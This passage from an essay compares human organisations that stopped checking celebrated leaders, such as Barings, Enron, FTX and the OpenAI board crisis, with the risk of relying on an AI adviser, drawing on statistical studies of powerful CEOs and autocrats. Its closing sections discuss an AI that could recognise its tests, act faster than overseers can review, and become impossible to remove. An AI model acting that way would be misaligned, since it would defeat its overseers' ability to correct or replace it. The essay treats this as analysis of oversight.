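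Other reports blame people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who do so outright. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The conflicting accounts can be reconciled. If an officer assumes that the software checks the age of its records when it was never designed to, relying on it can contribute to the deaths even if it works exactly as intended. The ministry's reviewers made the same mistake about a colleague.

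By mid-October 2026 the United States had still not published a full account of the strike. By March, a military inquiry had preliminarily concluded that the United States carried out the strike, two officials told The Intercept for *Pentagon Report* (2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's reporting that the Pentagon would withhold them until after the 3 November elections, although the inquiry's report had been nearly finished for months. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

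Even a complete report might not isolate the effect of AI. The military hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left little time for extra confirmation. It had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90% in recent years, and the team at the command responsible for the region had gone from ten people to one. At ten minutes per target, that person would have needed about four working weeks to review 1,000 targets. Nobody on those teams reviewed the school. Strikes based on old records can also kill people without any AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and American officials blamed faulty maps and databases. Maven's effect was probably to speed up targeting, since it cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, and people could keep up only by checking less.

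No account suggests that Maven had aims of its own or argued for the target. The strike is therefore evidence about people relying on AI rather than being persuaded by it. It shows that people can give up a check without anyone deciding to abolish it. This happened on the first day of the war, so it didn't take a long run of brilliant advice.

Torpey also describes a US special operations analyst whose chatbot wrongly reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. The military nearly boarded the ship. An officer can still try to confirm a confident false claim about one ship before acting, but in a list of a thousand targets, no single claim stands out.

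Since the Minab strike, Palantir has added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. They have reportedly caught some already. This is an improvement, but it also makes users' mistaken belief that Maven checks the intelligence partly true, so officers will now have a better reason to leave the checking to Maven.

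## Organisations that stopped checking a brilliant leader

Outsiders can only guess how far officers relied on Maven, because the military has not published its findings. When a large company collapses, investigators can usually read the minutes and emails and question the directors under oath. Their reports contain the most detailed evidence there is of how people stop checking someone who always seems to be right, though these cases involve human leaders, not AI. Some of the leaders were deceiving their employers, but employers and investors also lost money under leaders who were honest.

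### A record that the trader kept himself

Barings had been a merchant bank in London for more than 230 years when it collapsed in February 1995. Nick Leeson had joined its futures business in Singapore in 1992 as general manager and head trader. His main job was to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which traded the same Japanese contracts. He was supposed to buy on the cheaper exchange, sell the same amount on the more expensive one, and reverse both trades when the gap closed. Because the two positions cancelled out, a rise or fall in the market would have little effect on the bank.

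This normally earns modest profits safely, but Leeson reported spectacular ones. Managers considered him a "turbo arbitrageur" and proposed a bonus of $720,000 for 1994. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), managers acknowledged at one point that his trades brought in over 60% of the revenue from the bank's worldwide derivatives business.

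Banks normally have one team make trades and another, the back office, confirm and record them. Leeson ran both. The online case study *Not Just One Man* compares this to letting a cashier bank the day's takings without anyone checking them against the till receipts. Leeson hid unauthorised trades in an account numbered 88888 and had a consultant remove that account from the daily reports to London. He also traded between the hidden account and the official ones, then had his staff alter the recorded prices so that the official accounts showed the profits and the hidden one took the losses.

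The official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), compared the profits Nick Leeson reported with his actual results. The case study reproduces the figures.

| Period | Result Leeson reported | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million profit | £21 million loss |
| 1994 | £28.5 million profit | £185 million loss |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million profit | £619 million loss |

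Davis (1995) concluded in *Instead of biting the bullet and accepting the loss* that Leeson never made money from his trading in Singapore. The losses came to £827 million, or £927 million including the cost of closing his positions, while the bank had about £350 million of capital. The Dutch bank ING took over what was left.

In August 1994, internal auditors warned managers that Leeson's two roles were "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended that he give up four duties, including supervising the back office. A regional manager told the auditors that Leeson would do so immediately, but Leeson kept all four. When asked to appoint someone suitable to run the back office, senior managers replied that there wasn't enough work for a full-time risk manager.

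The profits were a warning, because bigger banks could have made the same simple trades and competed them away. Peter Baring, the chairman, told the inquiry that he had found the earnings "pleasantly surprising". Managers in London also sent Singapore enormous sums without independently checking why it needed them. They seem to have thought they were lending the money to clients, but Chancellor Kenneth Clarke told Parliament that they never asked why they were apparently lending these clients more than £300 million against only about £31 million of collateral (Hansard, 1995).

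Leeson ran both trading and settlement and began hiding losses almost as soon as he arrived, so the check on him was missing before he had any success. His success then gave his managers a reason not to restore it. Responsibility for him was also unclear, because two lines of management shared it and nobody accepted it for the whole of 1994.

The health ministry's 200 good recommendations were strong evidence of its AI's competence, but Leeson's record wasn't strong evidence of his, because he wrote it himself. A clerk who reported to somebody else could have caught him by comparing his figures with the exchange's, without being a better trader. According to a report quoted in The Independent, Barings could probably have averted collapse by acting at any time before February 1995.

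### Success taken as proof of character

Enron turned itself from an owner of pipelines and power plants into a global trader of energy contracts, and by 2001 it was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States. Its 15 directors were experienced. The chairman of the audit committee, for example, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school. All 13 past and present directors interviewed for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) indicated that they had trusted both the competence and the integrity of Enron's senior officers. They could recall only two occasions in many years when anyone had voted against a proposal.

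Enron's code of conduct banned employees from profiting personally from a company that did business with Enron. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, wanted to run private investment funds, called LJM, that would buy assets from Enron. He would know the lowest price Enron could accept, and the less his funds paid, the more he would make. Chairman Kenneth Lay agreed to waive the rule, and the directors approved the waiver three times between June 1999 and October 2000.

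Enron's directors approved Fastow's first fund by telephone, in an hour-long meeting that also covered a share split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. By the time they voted on the second fund, Fastow had approved a sales document for investors that advertised his inside access to Enron as a reason to invest. The bank Merrill Lynch released the document the day after the vote, and one director who received a copy threw it away unread.

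The directors did ask for controls, but hardly used them. The audit committee spent 15 to 30 minutes on its first annual review of LJM, using a single sheet of paper that described eight deals in ten words or fewer each. Directors assumed that Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president, was examining the deals and what Fastow earned from them, but Skilling testified that nobody had required him to approve the deals.

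Enron commissioned its own inquiry under William Powers, a law professor who joined the board to lead it. The inquiry found at least 13 cases in which the negotiators for both Enron and LJM reported to Fastow. He made at least $30 million from the LJM funds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. Fastow had told directors that he spent three hours a week on the funds, so over two years he would have made roughly $100,000 an hour.

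Enron went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. Thousands of employees lost their jobs and much of their retirement savings, and the company later warned that it might have to write down its assets by as much as $24 billion. Powers's panel concluded that many of the consequences "should and could have been avoided" (CNN Money, *Enron scathed in report*, 2002).

In May 1999 an accountant at Andersen, Enron's auditor, wrote to a colleague that the plan had "conflicts galore" and asked why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve it. This was the bluntest warning, but it never reached the board, and Andersen eventually approved the plan too. The directors did receive other warnings. In February 1999 the auditors told the audit committee that some of Enron's accounting was "at the edge" of acceptable practice. In May 2000 directors learned that one LJM fund had brought Enron over $2 billion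 of cash in six months, and nobody asked how Fastow had managed this while spending only three hours a week on the work.

Rules against conflicts of interest exist because nobody can inspect an officer's motives. The natural reading of what Enron's directors told the Senate is that, when they waived such a rule for a man they admired, they treated his success as evidence about his motives. But it was also convenient for them to say after the collapse that they had trusted him, and one legal team represented all 13 of them. Enron also paid its directors about $350,000 each in 2000, more than twice the average at large American companies, and some had other financial ties to the company. Directors with that much to lose might have kept quiet even if they didn't admire him.

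Investors put more than $1.8 billion into the cryptocurrency exchange FTX without taking a seat on its board. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had made his first fortune by buying bitcoin in the United States and selling it at a higher price in Japan. He said he would give nearly all his money away, and he asked Congress for more regulation of his industry. By early 2022 investors valued FTX at $32 billion. In November 2022 John Ray, who had managed what remained of Enron after its bankruptcy, took over FTX.

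FTX's software was meant to close the account of any customer whose losses exceeded their collateral. In the summer of 2019, on Bankman-Fried's instructions, his co-founder exempted Alameda, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned, so it could spend other customers' deposits. Around the same time, Bankman-Fried assured the public that Alameda's account was just like everyone else's. John Ray, who replaced him as chief executive, told the bankruptcy court in a declaration that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Staff had approved some payments with emojis in a chat, and many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting.

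A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The judge put customers' losses at $8 billion. The bankruptcy team eventually recovered enough to repay most customers the value of their accounts on the day FTX failed, but not enough to cover the rise in bitcoin's price since then.

There had been a warning four years earlier, in 2018, when a group of Alameda's early staff walked out. One of the company's co-founders later said that they left partly over risk management and business ethics. People who heard about the quarrel could easily have dismissed it as normal friction in a young company, especially after the founder who stayed became a billionaire. His promises to give to charity probably reassured them too, but such promises are weak evidence, because a fraudster has as much reason as Sobel's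 enemy to look like a friend.

### Luck read as skill

Brian Hunter bet on natural gas prices for Amaranth, a Connecticut hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and the wealthy). He did not hide his trades from his employer. In 2005 Hurricanes Katrina and Rita shut down gas production in the Gulf of Mexico, prices soared, and Hunter's bets made roughly $1 billion. When a rival fund tried to hire him, Amaranth's founder made him joint head of the energy desk and gave him control of his own trades to keep him. Hunter also moved to Calgary, about 2,000 miles from the head office.

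Senate investigators reported in 2007 that by the summer of 2006 he had used this freedom to build Amaranth's holdings to about 40% of all the contracts on the main New York exchange for gas in the coming winter, and about 75% of those for November. A trader with a position that large can't sell it without driving down the price. When gas prices fell in September, Amaranth lost about $6 billion, most of it within a few weeks, and shut down.

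Hunter's employers had seen signs of trouble. In December 2003 his desk at Deutsche Bank lost $51 million in a week. In May 2006 he lost about $1 billion at Amaranth and found his positions hard to exit. In August the New York exchange told Amaranth to reduce them, and Amaranth shifted much of its trading to an electronic exchange that had no position limits at the time. Regulators later accused Hunter of manipulating gas prices on certain days, and he paid $750,000 in 2014 to settle the case. But his managers knew roughly what he held, and their risk officers could see it.

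The promotion depended on how the fund judged his billion-dollar year. Suppose that one trader in 20 has real skill and a 30% chance of an enormous gain in any year, while the others only gamble heavily and have a 10% chance. After one enormous gain, the probability that a trader is skilled is only about 14%. Three such years in a row would raise it to about 59%. On these assumptions, a fund that promotes traders after one spectacular year will mostly promote gamblers and give them more money to bet.

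Long-Term Capital Management is a harder case because its partners really were brilliant. John Meriwether had run a famously profitable trading group at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, and two of his partners shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. After fees, their fund earned investors about 43% in 1995 and 41% in 1996, mostly by betting that small price differences between similar bonds would disappear.

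Lenders usually protect themselves by making a fund put down a deposit on each trade and asking what else it owes. A US government working group found that banks had let Long-Term Capital trade on generous terms with little information about its overall position. Each bank knew its own dealings with the fund and the partners' reputation. At the start of 1998 the fund had about $125 billion of assets and less than $5 billion of capital, so a 4% fall in the assets would have wiped out its capital.

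In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt. Frightened investors sold risky bonds and bought safe ones, and price differences that should have shrunk grew. The fund lost 44% of its value that month. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, worried that a sudden collapse would spread, brought together the fund's main creditors, and 14 of them put in $3.6 billion to wind it down slowly. The partners lost most of their fortunes.

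Nine months earlier, at the end of 1997, the partners had returned $2.7 billion to investors without shrinking their bets to match, which sharply increased the fund's borrowing for each dollar of capital. Any bank that insisted on seeing the whole balance sheet could have noticed this warning.

Nobody at Long-Term Capital needed to be dishonest for this to happen, and the partners' own money was at stake. Their record showed that they could make money in ordinary years, but it didn't include a year like 1998. Four years without a disaster are only enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the annual chance of one is below about 53%. The lenders needed to know how the bets would fare in a crisis, and they couldn't have learned that from a longer list of good months.

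### A skill carried into a new field

Ron Johnson built Apple's chain of shops from nothing into one that earned more per square foot than any other large American retailer. When the department-store chain J.C. Penney named him its next chief executive in June 2011, its shares rose about 17% in a day. Johnson put $50 million of his own money into the company, so investors had little reason to doubt his sincerity.

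Penney's customers were used to coupons and constant sales. The company had run 590 promotions in 2011, and nearly three quarters of its revenue came from goods sold at half price or less. Johnson thought this was a silly game with inflated prices, and in February 2012 he replaced the promotions with lower everyday prices across the whole chain. When colleagues suggested trying the change in a few shops first, as retailers normally do, Johnson reportedly answered that Apple didn't test. The directors, who had hired him to transform the company, let him go ahead.

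Customers stayed away. The first quarterly results under the new prices, published in May 2012, showed sales down by about a fifth. For the full 2012 financial year, the company reported that sales fell by a quarter, from $17.3 billion to $13 billion, and that it lost $985 million. The board replaced Johnson in April 2013, after he had spent 17 months in the job, and his successor brought the coupons back.

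Johnson's success at Apple was evidence mainly of how he would run shops like Apple's. Apple has few products, sets their prices itself and rarely discounts them, and the shops opened just as the company was inventing products that people queued overnight to buy. Nobody could separate Johnson's contribution from that of the products. The ministry faces the same difficulty if it goes from accepting its AI's bed lists to letting the AI buy drugs.

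Penney was already in decline when Johnson arrived, and it went bankrupt in 2020, long after he left, so his plan wasn't its only problem. His directors also kept the most important check, because they could still read the sales figures and dismiss him, and they eventually did both. A trial in 20 of the chain's roughly 1,100 shops would have exposed less than 2% of its business to his idea, and would probably have produced the same bad results within a few months.

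### When removal costs too much

Directors can also decide to remove a leader and find that they can't. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. This non-profit board controlled the company, and its directors had no duty to maximise profits. Their legal power to dismiss him was about as complete as a board's can be.

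Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. Over the weekend it offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. By Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed; he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said he regretted it. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return with a largely new board.

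The two sides still disagree about how to interpret this episode. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund and had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. On her account, the directors couldn't oversee Altman because they couldn't rely on what he told them.

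OpenAI's new board relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed people involved and examined more than 30,000 documents. The firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. It concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had not acted out of concern about product safety or the company's finances, and criticised them for moving quickly, without warning important parties or giving Altman a chance to respond. Many employees thought the old board was about to destroy a successful company for reasons it wouldn't explain. They also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

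If Toner is right, the company's dependence on Altman protected him from people who had good grounds for removing him, and if his supporters are right, it saved the company from a serious mistake. The pressure would have been much the same either way, because it came from what the company would lose if he left and not from whether the directors' complaint was true. The employees' letter is therefore poor evidence about who was right, but it is good evidence that a board can keep the formal right to remove someone after losing the practical ability to do so.

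Dependence of this kind can build up without anyone planning it. IBM launched its first personal computer in 1981 with an operating system licensed from Microsoft, then a small company. IBM saw the software as a minor component and let Microsoft keep the right to sell it to IBM's competitors. Within a few years, customers cared more about running Microsoft's software than about which company made the computer. Each step had saved IBM time or money, but by the time it wanted a different supplier, its customers wanted to stay with Microsoft.

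OpenAI's directors might have done better if they had prepared more. They had no permanent successor ready and no public explanation that staff could assess, and they had not secured the support of the company's largest investor. An organisation that wants to be able to remove its leader has to keep a tolerable alternative available while things are going well, when paying for one looks most wasteful.

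### Cases chosen because they failed

People wrote up all these cases except OpenAI's because they ended badly, which limits what we can learn from them. Suppose that 80% of organisations with a celebrated leader relax their checks, and that this makes no difference. Investigators who study only the disasters will still find relaxed checks in 80% of them, and will probably blame the disasters on that. To find out whether the checks matter, they would also have to count the organisations that relaxed them and did well, as statistical studies can.

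Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were, as Clarke acknowledged to Parliament: "I have hindsight. The board has hindsight." Auditors criticise hundreds of things a year, and most of them never bring down a bank. But a warning can still be worth acting on when disaster is unlikely. Suppose auditors object to 100 branches like Leeson's and only one is hiding losses. Hiring an independent clerk for every branch, at £50,000 a year each, would cost £5 million a year, and Barings lost more than 160 times that.

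Selection is a worse problem when people look for precedents to fit a conclusion. One online catalogue of historical analogies for AI risk, written with extensive help from an AI, describes 13 ways a superintelligence could go wrong and gives several precedents for each. It includes Enron as a case of people learning to satisfy their overseers, and the fight over Altman as a small preview of an AI that nobody can remove. One chapter covers hired protectors who turned on their employers, such as the Praetorian Guard, which murdered the Roman emperor Pertinax and auctioned his throne.

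The catalogue is useful for showing what can happen, and the Roman case shows that a guard strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to replace him. But the catalogue includes few guards who stayed loyal. The Swiss Guard has protected popes since 1506, and in 1527 most of its men died holding off an army while Clement VII escaped. Estimating how often bodyguards rebel would require counting the loyal guards too, along with the thousands of bodyguards historians had no reason to mention.

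In business, Warren Buffett belongs on the list of missing cases. He ran the investment company Berkshire Hathaway for some 60 years, until the end of 2025. In his later years he held about 30% of the votes, and his board included old friends, so his directors would have found it very hard to overrule him. By Berkshire's own figures, its shares gained an average of 19.9% a year between 1965 and 2024, compared with 10.4% for large American companies generally. At those rates, $100 would have grown to about $5.5 million in Berkshire shares and $39,000 in the wider group. Directors who insisted on second-guessing him might have made shareholders much less money.

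Buffett limited himself in ways the failed leaders did not. He borrowed little, kept a large cash reserve, held nearly all his wealth in Berkshire's shares and told shareholders about his worst purchases in his annual letters. Independent auditors checked the accounts. These habits may explain why light supervision worked, or Berkshire may have been lucky in its leader. One success, chosen because it was a success, can't show which explanation is right, and neither can six failures.

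Buffett himself once failed to check a manager he trusted. In January 2011 David Sokol, a star manager whom many people expected to succeed him, suggested that Berkshire buy the chemical company Lubrizol. Sokol mentioned in passing that he owned some of its shares. He had bought about $10 million worth days earlier, and Berkshire's offer raised their value by some $3 million. Berkshire's audit committee later found that he had broken company rules, though regulators brought no charges. Buffett told shareholders that he had made a big mistake by not asking Sokol when he had bought the shares.

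## Statistical studies of powerful leaders and weak boards

To learn whether light supervision usually ends as it did for Buffett's shareholders or as it did for Barings, researchers need a sample of leaders chosen without regard to outcome. Several researchers have built such samples by following hundreds of large companies or by listing every national leader since 1945.

Their findings bear on two claims that are easy to confuse. Weak checks on leaders might make organisations perform worse on average, or they might widen the range of results, with more disasters and more triumphs but almost the same average.

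### How success earns a licence

In 1958 the psychologist Edwin Hollander described how a group comes to tolerate behaviour from one member that it would not accept from another. A member earns what he called "idiosyncrasy credit" by being good at the group's work and keeping to its customs, and can later use up this credit by breaking with those customs. Colleagues consider a new employee who skips meetings a nuisance, but if someone who has been right for ten years skips them, they assume she has something more important to do.

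Hollander tested the idea two years later. Groups of four engineering students played a 15-round game with a fifth man who secretly worked for him and knew the right answer in 11 of the rounds. In some groups this man broke the agreed procedure from the start, for example by speaking out of turn, and in others only later. The groups followed his suggestions more often as the game went on, and they tolerated his rule-breaking more readily if he had followed the rules at first.

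This is often a sensible way to run a group, because a group that never let its best members try anything new would never improve. But the health ministry's AI would earn credit for every good bed list even if it were a strategic adviser.

### Powerful chief executives

In the 1980s, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how a second opinion affects decisions. Suppose each executive approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. If two executives must agree, and they judge independently, they approve 64% of the good projects and only 4% of the bad ones. Requiring both to agree blocks most of the bad projects that one executive would have approved, but also some of the good ones. Whether this improves the average result depends on how many projects are bad and how much each kind is worth.

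Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, looked for this pattern in 336 large American companies between 1992 and 1999. They counted a chief executive as powerful if he had founded the company, was the only manager on its board, or chaired the board while nobody else was president. Each month they compared each company's share return with the return predicted from the market's movement.

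When a founder was in charge, the gap was about 18% larger than average, after the researchers allowed for the company's age, size, debts and industry. Being the only manager on the board added about 5%, and holding several titles had no clear effect. The researchers combined the three signs of power into one score. Average returns were spread almost twice as widely in the fifth of companies with the highest scores as in the fifth with the lowest, and the highest-scoring group included both the best and the worst performers.

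Adams and colleagues found no evidence that companies with powerful chief executives did worse on average. However, they only studied companies that were among America's 500 largest in 1998, so the sample leaves out any company that a founder had ruined by 1997. They point out that this should make the range of company performance look narrower than it was. It should also make the average look better.

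Cause and effect could run the other way if companies in trouble look for a strong boss. *Are Dominant CEOs the Saviors of Troubled Firms?* (2017) found that struggling American computer companies were more likely to appoint one. Adams and colleagues checked the order of events and found that companies tended to have extreme results after their chief executive became the only manager on the board, but extreme results did not make that change more likely.

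They also made an estimate using founders' deaths, since a founder who has died can't be running the company, and the result was about four times as large. Taken literally, it means that having a founder running a company nearly doubles the swings in its share price, which is hard to believe. Companies whose founders have died are mostly old, so the method may have picked up some other difference between old and young companies.

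Two of their less noticed findings matter more for the question of checks. First, company results varied no more or less widely when the chief executive had helped choose directors, as happened in 40% of cases, even though this might be expected to weaken the board. Adams and colleagues suggest that outside directors may matter less than fellow managers, because the directors depend on the chief executive for information about the company. Second, in industries that leave managers little freedom, such as petroleum products, a chief executive's power had almost no effect on how much share returns varied.

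Smaller studies of the computer industry broadly agree that results vary more under powerful chief executives. *Dominant CEO, Deviant Strategy, and Extreme Performance* (Tang, Crossan and Rowe, 2011) examined 51 American companies from 1997 to 2003. Chief executives who far outranked their colleagues chose more unusual strategies and had bigger wins or bigger losses, though less so when the board was also powerful. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from a few companies in one industry during the dot-com boom and crash.

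Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick rated 111 computer-industry chief executives for narcissism, using signs such as the size of their photographs in annual reports. The more narcissistic executives made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies had "extreme and fluctuating" results, according to strategy+business' *The Line between Confidence and Hubris*, but did no better or worse on average.

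Some newer work is more favorable to powerful chief executives. Investors have reacted less extremely to their takeovers than to others, and more favorably on average. Zheng found that powerful chief executives perform better in uncertain times, possibly because they act faster and share more information with the board.

Leaders may also have little effect overall. Board Agenda (2021) reports a study by Bris and Zargari in which chief executives explained only about 2% of the variation in share returns. This needn't contradict the 18% figure, because a chief executive who makes one brilliant decision and one dreadful one may leave average returns unchanged but make them more volatile.

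### Praise and what comes after it

Enron's directors relaxed a rule for people they admired, and none of these measures of power captures admiration. In 1997 Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick published a study of the premiums paid in 106 large takeovers, meaning how far above the market price each buyer paid. Premiums were higher if the buyer's company had recently done well, if the press had praised its chief executive and if he seemed to have a high opinion of himself. Each highly favourable article went with a premium 4.8% higher, according to Vermeulen (2008), a former colleague of Hayward's.

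The buyers' shareholders lost money on average, and they lost more when the premium was higher. The link between the chief executive's pride and the premium was stronger when he chaired the board and when many of his own managers sat on it. Adams and colleagues treated other managers on the board as a limit on the chief executive's power, so the two groups of researchers counted nearly opposite things as weak oversight. Both readings are reasonable, since a manager on the board may know enough to object to the chief executive but also works for him.

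*Performance deviations and acquisition premiums* (2016) partly disputes the role of fame. It found that celebrity chief executives tended to pay smaller acquisition premiums than others did, and paid more only when their company's results departed from the industry average.

In *Superstar CEOs* (2009), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate compared chief executives who won major awards from business magazines with others who had seemed just as likely to win but hadn't. They needed this comparison because magazines give prizes after exceptional years, and ordinary years tend to follow whether or not the award has any effect. Over the next three years, the winners' shares did roughly 15% to 26% worse than the other group's, depending on the method. The winners also got higher pay, joined more outside boards and wrote more books. The effects were strongest in companies with weak governance.

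This is the best evidence that acclaim and weak checks together lower the average. It isn't conclusive, because the judges may have noticed something about the winners that wasn't in the researchers' data, such as an overvalued share price.

Directors can also become overconfident. Twardawski found that boards approved higher premiums and worse deals when their members had recently taken part in takeovers and credited themselves with their success. Such a board can be independent of its chief executive and still be a poor check on him, because a run of success has affected its judgement as well as his.

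A change in the law provided a better test of whether stronger boards help. After the Enron scandal, Congress and the stock exchanges required more independent directors and tighter controls. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* examines whether such restraints can moderate overconfident chief executives. In the version that Suman Banerjee, Mark Humphery-Jenner and Vikram Nanda published in 2015, companies run by these executives took fewer risks after the change, and their profits and market value improved. Companies that already met the new rules showed no such improvement, so the general economy is less likely to have been the cause.

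### Leaders of countries

Presidents and dictators are harder to study because economic conditions affect who holds power. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* notes that coups are less common when the economy is growing, and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during recessions. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got round this by studying 57 leaders since the Second World War who had died in office from natural causes or in accidents. They tested whether each country's growth changed after the death by more than it usually does.

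Jones and Olken found that economic growth did change when leaders died. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five in six leaders, adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. After 20 years, that would make an economy about a third larger. The effect came from autocracies, and was larger where no parties or legislature could contest the ruler's decisions. They found no effect in democracies, but only 22 of the deaths were of democratic leaders, so they could have missed a modest effect.

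Jones and Olken's test detects unusual changes in growth in either direction, so it shows that unconstrained leaders affect growth but not that they harm it. In a 2004 draft, they also wrote that growth seemed to improve after autocrats died. That would be a claim about the average change, but they left it out of the abstract of the 2005 version.

Even when leaders matter, it is difficult to tell which of them are good. If a typical country's growth varies by 5 percentage points from year to year for reasons unrelated to its leader, its average over ten years still varies by about 1.6 points through luck. A ruler whose country grew 3 points faster than expected over a decade probably deserves credit for only about half of the extra growth.

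In his 2011 dissertation, *The paths of glory*, the political scientist Gautam Mukunda argues that organisations usually filter their leaders. Colleagues judge a politician many times over the decades it takes to rise through a party, so whoever reaches the top is much like the runners-up. An unfiltered leader bypasses this process and may be very different from anyone it would have chosen. If the limits on the office are also weak, that leader can have an enormous effect.

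To test this, Mukunda used historians' rankings of American presidents and found that unfiltered presidents were far more likely to rank near the top or the bottom. In *Gautam Mukunda of Harvard explains the secret to being a better leader*, his interviewer puts the statistical significance at 99.97%. Mukunda's main example of an unfiltered president is Abraham Lincoln. He also contrasts two British prime ministers, the unfiltered Winston Churchill and the filtered Neville Chamberlain.

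There have been fewer than 50 presidents, though, and historians may rank some presidents near the top or bottom partly because they governed in dramatic times. Mukunda also examined eight famous leaders from business, science, the military and dictatorships, and classed all eight as unfiltered. This adds little evidence, because he picked them for being highly consequential.

### Average and range

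Founders, dominant chief executives, autocrats and unfiltered presidents all seem to produce more extreme results, both good and bad, although the takeover evidence points the other way and several of the samples are small. There is no good evidence that powerful leaders do worse on average. *Overconfident CEOs in Dire Straits* (Kowalzick, 2023) notes that even the effect of overconfidence on company performance is still largely unclear. Average results do seem to be worse when people have praised a leader heavily and the board is weak, which is also the case closest to the ministry's situation with its AI.

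A modestly wider range of results can make extreme results much more likely. Suppose that an organisation's yearly results follow a bell curve, and that a year three standard deviations below average destroys it. Such a year happens about once in 740 years. Adams and colleagues found that founders increased the month-to-month variation in share returns by 22%. If giving the leader a free hand widens the range of yearly results by the same amount, a ruinous year happens about once in 143 years. Over 50 years, the chance of ruin rises from about 6% to about 30%, even though the average year is no worse.

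Spectacularly good years become five times as common too, and an investor with shares in 100 companies may accept that trade-off. She can lose only what she put into each one, and a single huge success can pay for many failures. For the same reason, Mukunda gives venture capital as an example of when to choose an unfiltered leader. His other example is desperation, as when a country is about to lose a war. Neither applies to a reasonably prosperous society deciding whether to let one AI run it. No later success could make up for a failure that nobody survived or that left people unable to choose again.

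### How far the comparison with AI carries

A board that can't follow its chief executive's reasoning and a ministry that can't follow its AI's both judge their adviser by results. Both find checking burdensome and embarrassing when the results are good, and both become harder to separate from their adviser over time. These similarities concern the people doing the checking, so they should hold whether the adviser is a person or an AI.

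In some respects AI should be easier to supervise than a founder, because developers can test copies of it and retrain it. *Enter the Presidents*, a chapter in which Mukunda sets out his test, notes that researchers can't put different kinds of leaders in charge of different organisations to see what happens. Copying makes such experiments possible with AI advisers. A government could give the same model to 100 hospitals, require a second signature in 50 of them chosen at random, and compare the average and range of results. That would avoid most of the problems with the studies of founders, prizes and dead presidents, though it still wouldn't reveal what a strategic adviser planned to do later.

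Testing also filters AI models, but it may not work the way a long career does for politicians. Colleagues watch a politician handle increasing amounts of real power, and most people can't keep up a pretence for 30 years. A model may be tested for only a few weeks, recognise many of the tests, and then get a job that no earlier model has had. In Mukunda's terms, a model that passed every test could still be closer to an unfiltered leader like Lincoln than to a filtered one like Chamberlain.

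Other differences make AI harder to supervise. A board may meet every couple of months, and an AI could make thousands of decisions between meetings. J.C. Penney's directors needed more than a year of bad sales figures before they replaced Johnson. They had that much time because a chain of shops fails slowly.

An AI can also advise everyone at once. If 336 companies have different chief executives, and each has an independent 1% chance of ruining the company in a given year, three or four companies will fail each year on average. If all of them follow the same AI, and it has a 1% chance of making a ruinous mistake in a given year, the expected number of failures is the same, but all 336 companies fail together in one year out of 100 and none fail in the other 99. Studies that compare companies with one another can't detect this risk, because those companies don't share a leader.

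Human leaders also leave eventually. In the companies that Adams and colleagues studied, the chief executive had been in the job for about seven years on average, and even the most secure dictators in Jones and Olken's sample eventually died. Retirement and death have ended many bad regimes that no board or legislature could remove. An AI has no natural limit on its time in power, and if it helps to train its successor, replacing it may not change much.

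The largest difference between these cases and a superintelligence is in ability. Leeson's managers and Enron's directors could have understood what was going on if they had looked closely. The statistical studies compare people with somewhat more and somewhat less power, all within the normal human range. They suggest which way the effect of weak checks goes, but we can't use them to estimate its size when the adviser is far more capable than its reviewers. The finding that a chief executive's power hardly mattered in industries where outside conditions left managers little room to act may carry over better, because people can limit what an AI is able to do without understanding its reasoning.

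## Tests of ways to check an adviser more capable than its judge

People can check some answers without trusting the adviser or understanding how it found them. Splitting a 300-digit number into its two prime factors can take an enormous amount of computing, but anyone with a laptop can multiply the factors and see whether they give the original number.

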